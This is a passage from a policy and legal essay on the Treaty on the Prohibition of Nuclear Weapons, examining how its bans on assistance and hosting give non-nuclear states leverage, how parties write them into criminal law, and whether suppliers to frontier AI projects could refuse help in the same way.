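# Refusing to assist or host: the nuclear ban treaty as leverage for states without the bomb, and whether AI suppliers could do the same

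## What the treaty forbids and how refusing help could influence nuclear powers

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) is the only global treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. A United Nations conference adopted it on 7 July 2017, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. Its members agree not to make, keep or use nuclear weapons, which few of them had planned to do. They also agree not to help anyone's nuclear weapons programme or host anyone's nuclear weapons, and these two promises can affect the states that have the bomb. A government without an arsenal can keep these promises as a matter of conscience, but it can also treat them as leverage, on the reasoning that a programme is harder to sustain when it loses suppliers, sites and money. The same reasoning could apply to states that supply the chips, electricity, land or capital behind the most advanced AI systems.

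### Why states without the bomb wrote a ban

Under the older Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all parties, including five recognised nuclear powers, promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. By the 2010s, many non-nuclear governments thought they had kept their promise and got little in return. Rietiker and Mohr (2018), in *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a legal commentary for general readers, describe more than twenty years of stagnation. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, works by consensus, so any single member can block it.

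Supporters of a ban got around the blockage by shifting the debate to the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, traces the ban to the final document of the 2010 NPT review conference, which revived interest in that impact. Conferences in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna followed in 2013 and 2014. They dealt with what a detonation does to people and the chance of one happening by accident or miscalculation, questions on which a state with no nuclear weapons has as much standing as a state with thousands. The TPNW's preamble likewise says that the risks concern the security of all humanity and that every state shares the responsibility for preventing use. Rietiker and Mohr call civil society the main driving force, and groups such as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) brought their own drafts to the negotiations. ICAN won the Nobel Peace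 Prize in 2017, the year of the negotiations.

All the nuclear-armed states and most NATO members boycotted the talks, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*. Their absence made an unqualified ban possible, because almost none of the participating states had an arsenal, or an ally's arsenal, to protect. It also meant that no nuclear-armed state had agreed to the text.

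### The seven prohibitions

Article 1(1) applies "never under any circumstances", in war as in peace. In plain words, a state party (a state that has ratified or acceded to the treaty) may not:

- (a) develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons;
- (b) hand them, or control over them, to anyone;
- (c) receive them, or control over them, from anyone;
- (d) use them or threaten to use them;
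- (e) assist, encourage or induce anyone to do any of the things the treaty forbids;
- (f) seek or accept such assistance;
- (g) allow anyone to station, install or deploy nuclear weapons on its territory or in any place under its control.

The TPNW binds only states that consent to it, so the United States and China do not violate it by building warheads. The ban is also unlikely to become customary law that binds every state. All nine nuclear-armed states voted again in 2025 against the annual General Assembly resolution supporting the treaty, and a state that persistently objects to a custom while it is forming is generally not bound by it.

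Paragraph (e) partly overcomes that limit. It forbids parties to help "anyone" do what would be unlawful for a party, whether or not it is unlawful for the recipient. Lawyers roughly understand assistance as knowingly making a significant contribution. A party that contributes in this way to an American or Chinese warhead breaks the treaty, even though the state that builds the warhead does not. The treaty can therefore affect nuclear-armed states that haven't joined it, because its members must refuse to help them.

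The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) does not mention nuclear deterrence. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Compliance and compatibility with the prohibitions of the TPNW* explains that the treaty regulates acts, while deterrence is a state of mind that an adversary may or may not have. Possessing nuclear weapons, hosting them and threatening to use them are all banned, whether or not they deter anyone. The Monitor is a research project of Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation, and it measures every state against the treaty, including those that reject it.

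A state with nuclear weapons can join the treaty, though none has. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, it would have to take its weapons off operational status immediately and, within 60 days, submit a plan with deadlines for destroying them.

### Who is in and who is out

The treaty had 74 states parties and 25 signatories at the end of 2025, according to the 2026 edition of the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Tonga then acceded, becoming the 75th party, as The Simons Foundation's *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty* announced, and Gabon signed in September 2026. On 30 November, UN General Assembly President Khalilur Rahman gave the totals as 75 and 26, in a UN News report carried in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up 101 of the 197 states eligible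 to join. Signatories must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but its seven prohibitions bind them only 90 days after they ratify.

All nine nuclear-armed states remain outside the treaty: the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) and four that it does not (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea). So do 33 umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for their defence. Of these, 29 are NATO members. Australia, Japan and South Korea have bilateral arrangements with the United States, and Belarus relies on Russia. Some umbrella states also take part in nuclear sharing, in which an ally stations its weapons on their soil and, in NATO's version, trains the host's pilots to deliver them. The Monitor found seven states in 2025 whose conduct conflicted with the ban on hosting: Belarus, Belgium, Germany,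 Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, which also has its own arsenal.

States remain divided over the treaty. The nuclear-armed states and the states under the American nuclear umbrella stayed away from its first Review Conference, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). The conference closed on 4 December 2026 with a declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence, Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

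### Four routes from refusal to influence

A government can influence a nuclear power in four ways by refusing to help it. It can deny the weapons programme an input, raise the price of that input, make the whole activity disreputable, or change the politics of the power's allies.

Refusing help can hinder a weapons programme only if the programme needs something from outside that it cannot make at home or get from someone else. The Monitor found that all 99 parties and signatories complied with every prohibition in 2025, and that another 53 states outside the treaty behaved compatibly with it and could join without changing any policy. This is encouraging for the treaty as a norm, but it does little to deny help to nuclear powers, because a state that supplied nothing to an arsenal takes nothing away from it by joining. Tonga's accession, for example, deprived no weapons programme of a supplier.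 The states that do have assistance to withdraw are outside the treaty. The Monitor counted 38 whose conduct in 2025 conflicted with the ban on assistance, including all 33 umbrella states. That conduct included nuclear planning, strike exercises, logistical support and the production of key components.

A refusal that cannot stop a nuclear programme may still make it slower or more expensive. There is some evidence of this from Russia, whose new Sarmat intercontinental missile is more than eight years behind schedule. The Monitor lists economic sanctions among the causes of delay across Russia's strategic modernisation, along with inefficiency, poor quality control and the competing demands of the war in Ukraine. Nobody can say how much of the delay is due to sanctions. Russia has carried on despite the delays, and so has the United States, whose own modernisation programme is late, over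 budget and may cost $2 trillion. ICAN, cited in the Monitor, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, almost $10 billion more than the year before. A refusal that added $1 billion a year would raise that spending by 1%, about a tenth of the increase the nine chose to make in a single year. Governments that regard these weapons as essential to survival will accept a great deal of extra cost.

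Most supporters of the treaty put their hopes in stigma instead. The Arms Control Association accepts that the treaty eliminates no weapons by itself but thinks it can help to delegitimize them. Sanders-Zakre and Shelden (2026), who both work for ICAN and are unsurprisingly more optimistic, argue in *One Year In* that most of the world's governments are strengthening norms against nuclear weapons and building a framework for their elimination. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) makes the most general claim, that every non-nuclear state that joins the treaty, or merely stops opposing it, adds to the political pressure for disarmament. If that is right, even Tonga can add to the pressure. The treaty's drafters had a model in the conventions on landmines and cluster munitions, whose language the preamble echoes. But stigma only affects those who care about it.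 A bank or a component maker may care a good deal, but a defence ministry that has heard the argument for decades may not care at all.

Refusal probably has most to gain among the allies, since umbrella states have the bases, aircraft, planning staff and factories that they could withhold. Most are also democracies where the treaty has supporters, though those supporters have so far lost. In September 2026 a committee of the Spanish parliament voted on a motion for Spain to move towards accession, which would have been a first for a NATO member. In *Will Spain vote to join the TPNW*, ICAN called the vote the parliament's most concrete step yet and expected the government to back it. The motion failed because the Socialists, the larger party in the governing coalition, abstained, according to Público's *La abstención del PSOE impide que el Congreso apruebe la propuesta* (2026). The Socialists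 said they shared the aim of disarmament but wanted to advance in coordination with NATO allies. Japan's government declined even to observe the treaty's third meeting, in March 2025, despite what Arms Control Today described as strong domestic pressure after an organisation of atomic bomb survivors won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. Some umbrella states had sent observers to the first two meetings, but none of the 31 that vote against the treaty came to the third. Voters in allied states may dislike nuclear weapons but fear Russia more, and the Monitor links the retreat to the security situation in Europe.

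### How much a refusal withholds

Stigma and allied politics resist measurement. Denial and cost do not, and a government can estimate three things before it refuses anything.

One is the *unmet share*, the part of a project's need for an input that no other supplier can cover by a given date. Another is the *replacement time*, how long the project needs to replace what it has lost. The last is what the refusing state loses by refusing.

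Take an invented case. A state supplies 30% of an input that a project needs, and stops. Rival suppliers can cover 20 percentage points within a year. The unmet share at the end of that year is 10%, a third of what the supplier's position in the market seemed to promise. In symbols, if *s* is the share withdrawn and *r(t)* the share that others can add by time *t*, then

unmet share at time *t* = max(0, *s* − *r(t)*),

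and the replacement time is the first moment at which this reaches zero. If the rivals expand at a steady pace, it reaches zero after eighteen months. Over those eighteen months the gap shrinks evenly from 30% to nothing, so it averages 15%, and the total shortfall comes to 22.5% of one year's need. A stockpile equal to 82 days of normal consumption would cover all of it. A project that saw the refusal coming could lay in that much and never notice.

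If the rivals refuse too, at least 30% stays unmet for as long as they hold together. This is the practical case for a treaty over one supplier refusing alone, because a shared ban on assistance binds the suppliers who would otherwise step in. The case weakens to the extent that those suppliers stay out of the treaty or the project can make the input itself.

Any such estimate should measure the project's need, because a country's total consumption can mislead badly. A government short of some material will normally supply its weapons programme first and let civilian buyers go without, so if a state that provides 30% of a nuclear power's imports stops supplying it, the arsenal may still get all it needs. The effect of a shortage also depends on what is missing. A 10% shortage may halt a production line that cannot run without the missing part, or it may only lead the programme to be a little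 more frugal.

The refusing state keeps losing income even as the pressure it exerts fades. In the invented case, it loses the income from the full 30% from the first day, and is still losing it after eighteen months, when the project no longer lacks anything. It also faces retaliation, and an umbrella state could lose its ally's protection. A government that hopes for a concession therefore has to win it early or have reasons for refusing that do not depend on winning one.

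### Why the comparison with AI arises

A frontier AI project is an effort to train or run the most capable AI systems. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers as it processes enormous quantities of data. Both training a model and running it for users require processing capacity, called compute, which comes from very large numbers of specialised chips housed in data centres. These need land, cooling and as much power as a city, and investors must pay for all of it long before any revenue arrives. Most states have no such project, just as most have no bomb, and some fear where the projects may lead, above all to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Yet several of these states make the equipment, host the data centres or provide the money. Their position resembles that of the non-nuclear states in 2017, but they may have an advantage. An established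 nuclear power already has its warheads and makes most of what it needs to maintain them, whereas to stay at the frontier, an AI project must keep buying new chips and finding new sites, often abroad, which gives suppliers and host states repeated chances to refuse.

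## Drafting a ban on assistance and putting it into national law

A government that wants to refuse help with nuclear weapons has to define help broadly enough to stop its companies from supplying parts, but not so broadly that it gives up trade and alliances it wants to keep. Article 1(1)(e) of the TPNW forbids parties to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone to engage in any activity" that the treaty prohibits for its parties.

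They defined none of these words, although the Netherlands asked for definitions during the talks and Singapore complained that the provision was unclear (Casey-Maslen 2018, *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*). The fullest account of the wording is *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, a briefing note from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's interpretation does not bind states, but others who assess compliance apply much the same tests.

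### The words of the clause

To assist is to help. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* gives as examples money for warhead production, exported components, conventional military support for a nuclear strike, expert information and seconded scientists. To encourage is to persuade, or try to persuade, someone to begin or continue a forbidden activity. A government can do this by adopting a policy document, and the encouragement lasts until the government clearly withdraws its support. To induce is to offer something in exchange for the activity. This is also a way of encouraging it, so the third verb adds little.

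"In any way" extends the ban to indirect help, such as a part that reaches a weapons factory through a middleman. The ICRC thinks a government can also break the treaty by failing to act. "Anyone" covers companies, individuals and armed groups as well as states. As Casey-Maslen points out, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 barred help only to states and international organisations. Negotiators widened the wording twenty years later for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and most disarmament treaties since have copied it.

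The NPT contains an older version of the promise, in which the five recognised nuclear powers undertook not to help other states get the bomb. The TPNW reverses the roles, with states that don't have the bomb undertaking not to help the nuclear powers keep it.

A party can break this promise even if its help achieves nothing, for example by supplying a warhead project that later collapses. Norwegian People's Aid sensibly limits this to cases where the forbidden activity is under way or close to starting, because a party can't contribute significantly to something that is only a theoretical possibility.

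### When help counts as assistance

Read literally, "in any way" might cover a baker who sells bread to a missile factory. Lawyers exclude such cases with two tests. Under the *significant contribution test*, help counts as assistance only if it contributes significantly to the forbidden act, though it need not be essential or direct. Under the *knowledge test*, the party must know that its conduct would aid that act in the ordinary course of events.

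Both tests draw on Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Article 16 makes a state responsible for helping another to commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful for the helper to commit. The text does not include the word "significant", but most authorities read it as requiring the help to be significant. The ICRC considers it reasonable to infer the same requirement from the TPNW, though nobody at the 2017 conference expressly discussed the need for a causal link.

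The TPNW goes further in one respect than Article 16, which applies only when the state receiving help is itself breaking the law. Article 1(1)(e) of the TPNW forbids help even to states that never accepted the treaty.

Under the significant contribution test, it does not matter whether other suppliers would replace the help. In the earlier invented example, a supplier provides 30% of what a project needs, and rivals can cover 20 percentage points of that within a year. The supplier's sales plainly contribute significantly, so a party would have to stop them, even though the project would be only 10% short a year later. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a helper need not pay compensation for a wrong that would clearly have occurred without its help, but the help is still unlawful. The treaty can therefore oblige a party to refuse even when refusing achieves nothing. A government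 that wants leverage needs an estimate of the share that rivals could not replace, as well as a legal opinion.

The helper's state of mind is more controversial. Everyone accepts that a government breaks the rule if its purpose in helping is to facilitate the wrongful act. Most authorities think it is enough that the government knows its help will do so. A minority would require purpose, citing the Commission's commentary, which refers to help given "with a view to facilitating" the act.

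This difference decides most commercial cases. Suppose a firm in a state party sells heat-resistant fibre to a foreign rocket maker that builds both space launchers and nuclear missiles. The firm wants the money and its government wants the jobs. Neither aims to arm anybody, so a purpose test would allow the sales to continue indefinitely. Under a knowledge test, the government would have to stop them once it knew that a significant quantity of the fibre was going into the missiles.

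Governments can plead ignorance. In a strong case, such as the supply of enriched uranium to a country with an active weapons programme, the ICRC would infer knowledge from the facts and leave the supplier to prove otherwise. But its explanation of knowledge is looser than its test. It says a party knows enough if it is reasonably sure that its conduct was "capable of" making a significant contribution. Almost every exporter of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, knows that much, so the phrase, taken literally, would cover a good deal of ordinary trade. The ICRC cannot intend this, since it accepts transfers of nuclear equipment and material for peaceful purposes. A better standard would be that the party is reasonably sure its conduct "would" make a significant contribution.

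### What the negotiators rejected

At the conference, Sweden proposed putting "intentionally" in front of "assist", which would have required purpose, but the other states did not accept the amendment. The ICRC infers that most of them did not want to confine the ban to deliberate help. That inference is reasonable but hardly conclusive, because delegations reject amendments for many reasons.

Some delegates did speak in terms of knowledge. When the conference considered a separate ban on transit, the passage of nuclear weapons through a party's territory, Brazil suggested that it should apply only to a state that "knowingly" allowed it. Austria thought a separate ban unnecessary because knowingly allowing transit was already assistance. South Africa argued similarly against a separate ban on financing, saying that the treaty already covered any state that knowingly took part. The conference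 dropped the transit ban, so Brazil's "knowingly" never qualified the assistance clause. Citing Brazil in support of the knowledge test therefore overstates what the record shows.

Austria later took a narrower view. In May 2018 Thomas Hajnoczi, who headed the foreign ministry's disarmament department, wrote in an email that the clause refers to measures taken "with the object and purpose of actively supporting" forbidden activities. This is close to the requirement that Sweden had failed to get into the text. The email also said that a state does not break the treaty merely by belonging to an alliance with nuclear powers or joining their military exercises, so Hajnoczi may have been trying to calm nervous allies. Austria's opinion matters because it was one of the ban's leading sponsors, but an email sent ten months after the conference adopted the treaty cannot change the treaty itself.

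The Austrian reading would give a government almost no leverage. Companies sell to weapons programmes for the money, so a ban that applied only to those who wanted the weapons built would not cover most of the trade.

### The same clause in the landmine and cluster munitions treaties

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines contains the identical clause, and its parties argued over it for years. Many of them had soldiers serving alongside the forces of states that had not given up mines, above all the United States. Human Rights Watch's *The Prohibition on Assistance in the Mine Ban Treaty (Article 1)* (2009) describes how widely the parties' interpretations differed. Australia declared that "assist" meant "actual and direct physical participation", which left its troops free to guard foreign soldiers laying mines. Brazil thought a joint operation unlawful if a party drew direct military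 benefit from an ally's mines, even without handling them. Norway would let its forces shelter behind an existing minefield but not strengthen it.

Practice converged somewhat. By 2009 there was an informal understanding that parties may not plan for the use of mines, train others to use them, ask others to lay them, guard or transport them, or agree to rules of engagement that permit their use. Forty-three parties had said they would take no part in planning or carrying out mine use in joint operations. Many also agreed that "mere participation" in an operation with a non-party was lawful.

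In 2004, two committee chairs proposed a text defining what was forbidden, but the attempt failed. Japan objected that the text amounted to new rules and would keep some countries out of the treaty. Germany saw "no merit in defining behavior which it knows it cannot live up to", because its agreements with allied forces on its soil limited its jurisdiction over them. Membership was a reasonable concern, but without a definition, two parties could make the same promise and withhold quite different kinds of assistance.

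Negotiators of the Convention on Cluster Munitions made larger concessions in 2008. They left out "in any way" because, Casey-Maslen reports, some NATO members wanted to be able to plan the use of cluster munitions jointly with the United States. They also added Article 21, which lets parties join military operations with states outside the convention that might do what it forbids. The TPNW restored "in any way" and has nothing like Article 21, so its parties have no exemption if their military cooperation with a nuclear-armed state comes to involve nuclear weapons. They may still train and fight beside such states, because ordinary military cooperation does not contribute significantly to any nuclear weapons activity.

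### Can an ally of a nuclear power join?

NATO's founding treaty doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but all its members have endorsed a strategic concept, the alliance's main policy document, that supports possessing them. In 2024 they also declared nuclear deterrence the cornerstone of their security. Norwegian People's Aid counts such endorsements as encouragement. The question is whether a member that wants to join the TPNW would have to leave NATO or only withdraw its endorsements.

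Casey-Maslen argues that a NATO member could join the treaty and stay in the alliance. NATO's strategic concept is a political declaration, and a later treaty commitment overrides it in international law. NATO members have long added footnotes to alliance documents they partly disagree with. A new party to the treaty could add one stating that it does not support the possession or use of nuclear weapons on its behalf, and it would then have to avoid endorsing similar language in future. Casey-Maslen also finds it odd that, under the opposing view, a nuclear-armed state could join with its warheads and comply while it dismantled them, but an umbrella state would be in breach from the first day.

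It is slightly uncertain how far the state would have to disown its earlier endorsements. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's online guide, *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement*, says "it could be argued" that ratification by itself remedies them. The Monitor's 2026 report makes the same claim without that qualification, but Casey-Maslen edits the report, so its agreement with the 2018 article is not independent confirmation. A careful government would disown the endorsements in an explicit statement rather than rely on ratification alone.

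Kazakhstan is a party to the TPNW and belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, an alliance led by Russia, which makes it a partial precedent for NATO members such as Norway and Canada. But the organisation has never adopted an official document giving itself a nuclear dimension, so Kazakhstan had much less to renounce than they would.

In October 2016, before the negotiations began, the United States warned in a paper circulated to NATO that a ban could delegitimise nuclear deterrence and force a member to repudiate American statements that the United States would defend it with nuclear weapons. Casey-Maslen accepts that the warning about repudiation was accurate. The United States also suggested that a party to the treaty might feel legally bound to block all NATO nuclear cooperation, including cooperation it had no part in. Casey-Maslen thinks this was wrong, because a party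 must refrain from helping but has no duty to disarm its allies. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, voted against the text and called it incompatible with its NATO obligations.

Casey-Maslen has the stronger legal argument. An ally can join the ban treaty, remain in NATO and keep exercising with American troops. But the allies who object value NATO largely for its nuclear guarantee, which a state gives up when it rejects the use of nuclear weapons on its behalf. Showing that they could legally stay in NATO therefore does little to reassure them.

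Allies differ greatly in what else they would have to give up. In Norwegian People's Aid's table of conduct in 2025, 17 of the 33 umbrella states conflict with the assistance clause only by endorsing nuclear doctrines and taking part in nuclear planning. Portugal, one of the 17, could comply by recording its dissent from nuclear doctrine in a footnote and no longer attending NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where France has never sat. Germany, Italy and Belarus conflict with the clause in all seven categories assessed, which include aircraft, logistics and the production of components. The states that would have to change least to join therefore also have the least assistance to withhold.

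### The case of Airbus

Production raises another difficulty because companies do most of it, and a company can have its headquarters, shareholders and factories in different countries. Airbus Defence and Space owns 37.5% of the missile maker MBDA and 50% of ArianeGroup. MBDA makes the cruise missile that carries French air-launched warheads and is working on its successor. ArianeGroup is the lead contractor for maintaining and modernising the M51, the ballistic missile aboard French submarines. Suppose Germany, the Netherlands and Spain all joined the TPNW and let Airbus carry on as before.

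The two joint ventures would easily meet the significant contribution test. France needs missiles to deliver its warheads, and Norwegian People's Aid treats a ballistic missile as a key component of a nuclear weapon. It is less clear whether Airbus assists merely by owning part of the ventures. Norwegian People's Aid thinks a company may assist through a joint venture even if it contributes nothing material itself. That would be hard to argue for a passive investor with a few shares, but it reasonably describes Airbus, which owns half of ArianeGroup.

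The purpose of the missiles is public knowledge, so nobody could plead ignorance. Airbus corresponded with campaigners about the TPNW in 2018 and has said that it regards its subsidiaries' work as indivisible from the group's.

It is harder to say why any of the three states should be responsible for what Airbus does. Norwegian People's Aid holds that a state is responsible whenever a company acting on its territory breaches a disarmament treaty. Under general international law, however, a state is normally responsible for a private company's acts only if it directs or controls the company or neglects a duty of its own. Article 5 of the TPNW creates such a duty by obliging parties to prevent and suppress forbidden activities by persons under their jurisdiction. If Germany were a party, it would therefore break the treaty by taking no action against Airbus, whether or not the company's acts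 were legally attributable to it.

Of the three, Germany has the closest connection. Airbus Defence and Space has its headquarters there, and the German state owned 10.82% of Airbus at the end of 2024, which gave it an indirect stake of about 4.1% in MBDA and 5.4% in ArianeGroup. The parent company has its headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch would have to act too. The case against Spain is the weakest, since it rests on an Airbus office there and a state shareholding of 4.08%. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2019* (2019) did not include Spain among the 11 states it then found to be assisting.

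All three could comply by making Airbus sell its stakes. If a French buyer took them and kept the same engineers in the same jobs, France would lose nothing, so the unmet share would be zero. The three states would have some leverage only if Airbus withdrew people, plants or know-how that France could not quickly replace.

### From treaty to criminal law

Private companies and individuals provide so much of the assistance that it is not enough for a government to refrain from assisting. Article 5 of the ban treaty requires each party to take all appropriate legal and administrative measures, including criminal penalties, against prohibited activities by people or on territory under its jurisdiction or control. The NPT contains no such requirement.

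Only two parties, Ireland and Niue, have passed laws specifically to carry out the TPNW. According to Norwegian People's Aid, at least 20 more have constitutions or legal traditions that automatically make a ratified treaty part of domestic law. But the treaty sets no penalties, and in most legal systems a court cannot imprison someone under a rule that provides no punishment. Austria is one of these states, and it relies on older laws for the penalties. Its criminal code provides up to ten years in prison for making or acquiring a nuclear weapon and punishes those who help as though they had done it themselves.

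Many other parties rely on laws their parliaments passed for other purposes, often to stop terrorists. Nineteen, including South Africa, Malaysia and Mexico, prohibit only activity that lacks official authorisation. Such laws may deter smugglers, but they won't restrict a supplier with a licence.

Ireland legislated before it ratified the treaty because it needed the legislation to join, according to the *Statement by Minister for the Diaspora and International Development* by Ciarán Cannon, who introduced the bill. The *Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act 2019*, in the Irish Statute Book, covers omissions as well as acts. It also requires courts to presume that a nuclear device is meant for a hostile purpose or for use in armed conflict unless the evidence raises a reasonable doubt. This presumption was added late and modelled on a 2011 biological weapons law, according to the Dáil Éireann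 debate *Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Bill 2019* (2019). Niue's parliament passed its own law in March 2021, ICAN reports. New Zealand, also a party to the treaty, still relies on the *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987*, which is better known for keeping out nuclear-armed ships.

| | Ireland, 2019 | Niue, 2021 | New Zealand, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help that is a crime | Assisting, encouraging or inducing an offence under the Act | Everything in Article 1 of the TPNW, including assistance | Aiding, abetting or procuring any person to make, acquire, possess or control a nuclear explosive device |
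| Reach beyond the territory | Irish ships and aircraft; members of the Defence Forces | Persons otherwise under Niue's jurisdiction | Citizens and residents who work for the Crown |
| Maximum penalty | Life imprisonment, a fine or both | Ten years, a fine or both; a fine for companies | Ten years |
| Company officers | Liable for consent, connivance or wilful neglect | Liable for consent, connivance or negligence | No specific rule |

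Ireland's penalties are the heaviest, but its ban on assistance may not cover help given to weapons programmes abroad. The Irish Act punishes anyone who assists an offence *under the Act*, and outside Ireland the Act applies only on Irish ships and aircraft and to members of the Defence Forces. An engineer who builds a warhead in France or China therefore commits no offence under the Act. On a literal reading, an Irish company that sells parts to that engineer has not assisted an offence either. A court might read the section more broadly in light of the treaty, but criminal courts usually resolve such doubts in favour of the accused.

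New Zealand's older Act is worded better on this point. It forbids citizens and residents, while they are in New Zealand, to aid "any person", wherever that person is and whatever law applies there. But a New Zealander who emigrates to work in a foreign weapons laboratory commits no crime under the Act unless the New Zealand government is the employer. The Attorney-General must also consent to any prosecution, so a government under pressure from an ally could quietly drop a case.

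The Irish and New Zealand definitions of a nuclear weapon both exclude the means of delivery if it is separable from the device. An Irish or New Zealand firm in MBDA's position could therefore argue that it had made a missile, not a nuclear weapon. Prosecutors might answer that the firm had helped someone else to possess or deploy a nuclear weapon, but they would have to persuade a court of a point that the treaty's commentators regard as settled.

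If a state has no criminal offence that covers assistance, its refusal binds the government and hardly anyone else. Ministers can decline to sell what the state owns, and export controls may stop physical goods at the border. But a consultant can still fly abroad, and a firm can still email designs or move the work to a foreign subsidiary. The police may know about this and still be unable to charge anyone.

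Leaks of this kind quickly reduce the pressure. In the invented case, if private firms went on supplying a third of what their government had promised to withhold, the share withdrawn would fall from 30% to 20%, and rivals would close the gap after twelve months instead of eighteen. The total shortfall would drop by more than half, from 22.5% of a year's need to 10%. Most of today's parties have no firms that could do this, so gaps in their laws make little difference to any arsenal. Germany and Italy do have such firms, and either would need a working criminal law from the day it joined.

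## Refusing territory: stationing, ship visits and missile test ranges

Refusing territory is harder to get around than refusing parts or expertise, because a government decides for itself who may use its air bases, harbours and missile ranges. Non-nuclear states have given nuclear powers access to all three, and a few have tried to withdraw it.

### What counts as hosting

The ban on hosting in Article 1(1)(g) covers "any stationing, installation or deployment". The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on allowing stationing, installation, or deployment* treats it as a ban on one form of assistance and says it also applies to land that a party occupies abroad, even unlawfully. The NPT does not formally forbid a recognised nuclear power to keep weapons in a non-nuclear state if that power retains control over their use, whereas the TPNW bans hosting them regardless of who controls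 them.

"Deployment" is the broadest of the three words because it requires neither an agreement nor any construction. The Monitor's rule of thumb, which is not in the treaty, is that weapons normally have to stay for at least 72 hours to count as deployed, though a shorter stay might be enough when tension is high. Taken literally, this would let a nuclear-armed ship spend two nights in port, leave, and come back the following week. A government that wants to keep such ships out needs a stricter rule of its own.

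A short visit may also break the separate ban on assistance. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a port that provides significant services to a submarine designed specifically to carry nuclear weapons is probably assisting in their possession. A party may generally host and refuel bombers and fighter-bombers that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, unless their mission is clearly nuclear. Most visits by American military aircraft therefore remain lawful.

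### Ninety days to remove the weapons

A state that hosts foreign nuclear weapons can join the treaty first and have them removed afterwards. Article 2 gives it 30 days to declare that the weapons are there. Article 4(4) requires it to ensure their prompt removal, and the first meeting of the parties, in 2022, set a limit of 90 days. The treaty takes effect for a new party 90 days after it ratifies, so the host has about six months in all. A nuclear-armed state that joins with its arsenal intact has up to ten years to destroy it.

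The host's deadline can be short because the host only has to get the weapons off its territory, and nobody has to dismantle them. If the United States flew its bombs from Germany to England, Germany would have complied in full and the American arsenal would be the same size.

The host must, however, ensure the removal of weapons that it neither owns nor holds. American personnel keep custody of the bombs in Europe under classified bilateral agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice a host must give. A prudent government would agree on the removal with the owner before ratifying the treaty.

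Nuclear powers have often withdrawn weapons they stationed abroad. The Monitor counts at least 19 states, among them Canada, Greece, Mongolia and South Korea, that are believed to have once hosted American, Soviet or British nuclear weapons and no longer do. Some of these governments did not know the weapons were there, so they could hardly have asked for their removal. The count therefore shows that weapons can be withdrawn, but it does not measure how well refusal works.

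### Why the treaty leaves out transit

The May 2017 draft already omitted a ban on transit, pending further talks, as the Arms Control Association's *Ban Talks Advance With Treaty Draft* reported. *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (Ritchie, Borrie and Caughley, 2017) listed transit among the most challenging issues of the final session.

*Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (Caughley and Mukhatzhanova, 2017), a guide for negotiators from the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that no state spoke against a transit ban in March 2017. A ban would still be difficult in practice, because states must respect freedom of navigation under the law of the sea and a coastal state can hardly control what passes offshore. Earlier treaties offered little to copy. Of the five regional treaties that set up nuclear-weapon-free zones, the Latin American one does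 not mention transit, and the other four let each member decide whether to accept it. The Southeast Asian treaty also extends its zone to continental shelves and exclusive economic zones. The unclear consequences of this extension for passing ships seem to be a main reason why the five recognised nuclear powers had not signed the treaty's protocol by 2017.

Campaigners wanted the transit ban because it might have affected states that would never join the treaty. Aotearoa Lawyers for Peace and Parliamentarians for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Disarmament argued in *The ban treaty, transit and national implementation*, a working paper for the conference, that few other provisions could directly affect what nuclear-armed states do. In *Affecting operations*, a bulletin published during the talks, Acheson (2017) also expected the ban to affect military operations significantly and found it hard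 to take the technical objections at face value.

Those objections had some merit, though. Navies design missile submarines to escape detection, and few of the states at the conference could have found one. Ecuador pointed out that a 1979 convention already bars its parties from letting nuclear material through their ports and airports without safeguards, and asked why they could not promise the same for weapons. The working paper called this a valid point but noted that the convention covers material for peaceful purposes, which inspectors can check. Nuclear powers keep the locations of their missile submarines secret.

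Ecuador also suggested a compromise, under which parties would promise never to *permit* transit but would have no duty to detect or prevent it. This dealt well with the problem of detection, because a government always knows what it has permitted, but the conference did not adopt it. Austria's view that knowingly allowing transit already counts as assistance leads to much the same result, though other parties are free to disagree.

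### The seven present hosts

None of the seven hosts has joined the treaty. The figures below are the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's estimates for early 2026.

| Host | Base | Foreign nuclear weapons | How far opposition has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Kleine Brogel | 10–15 US bombs | Senate called unanimously for removal in 2005; parliament narrowly rejected a motion in 2020 |
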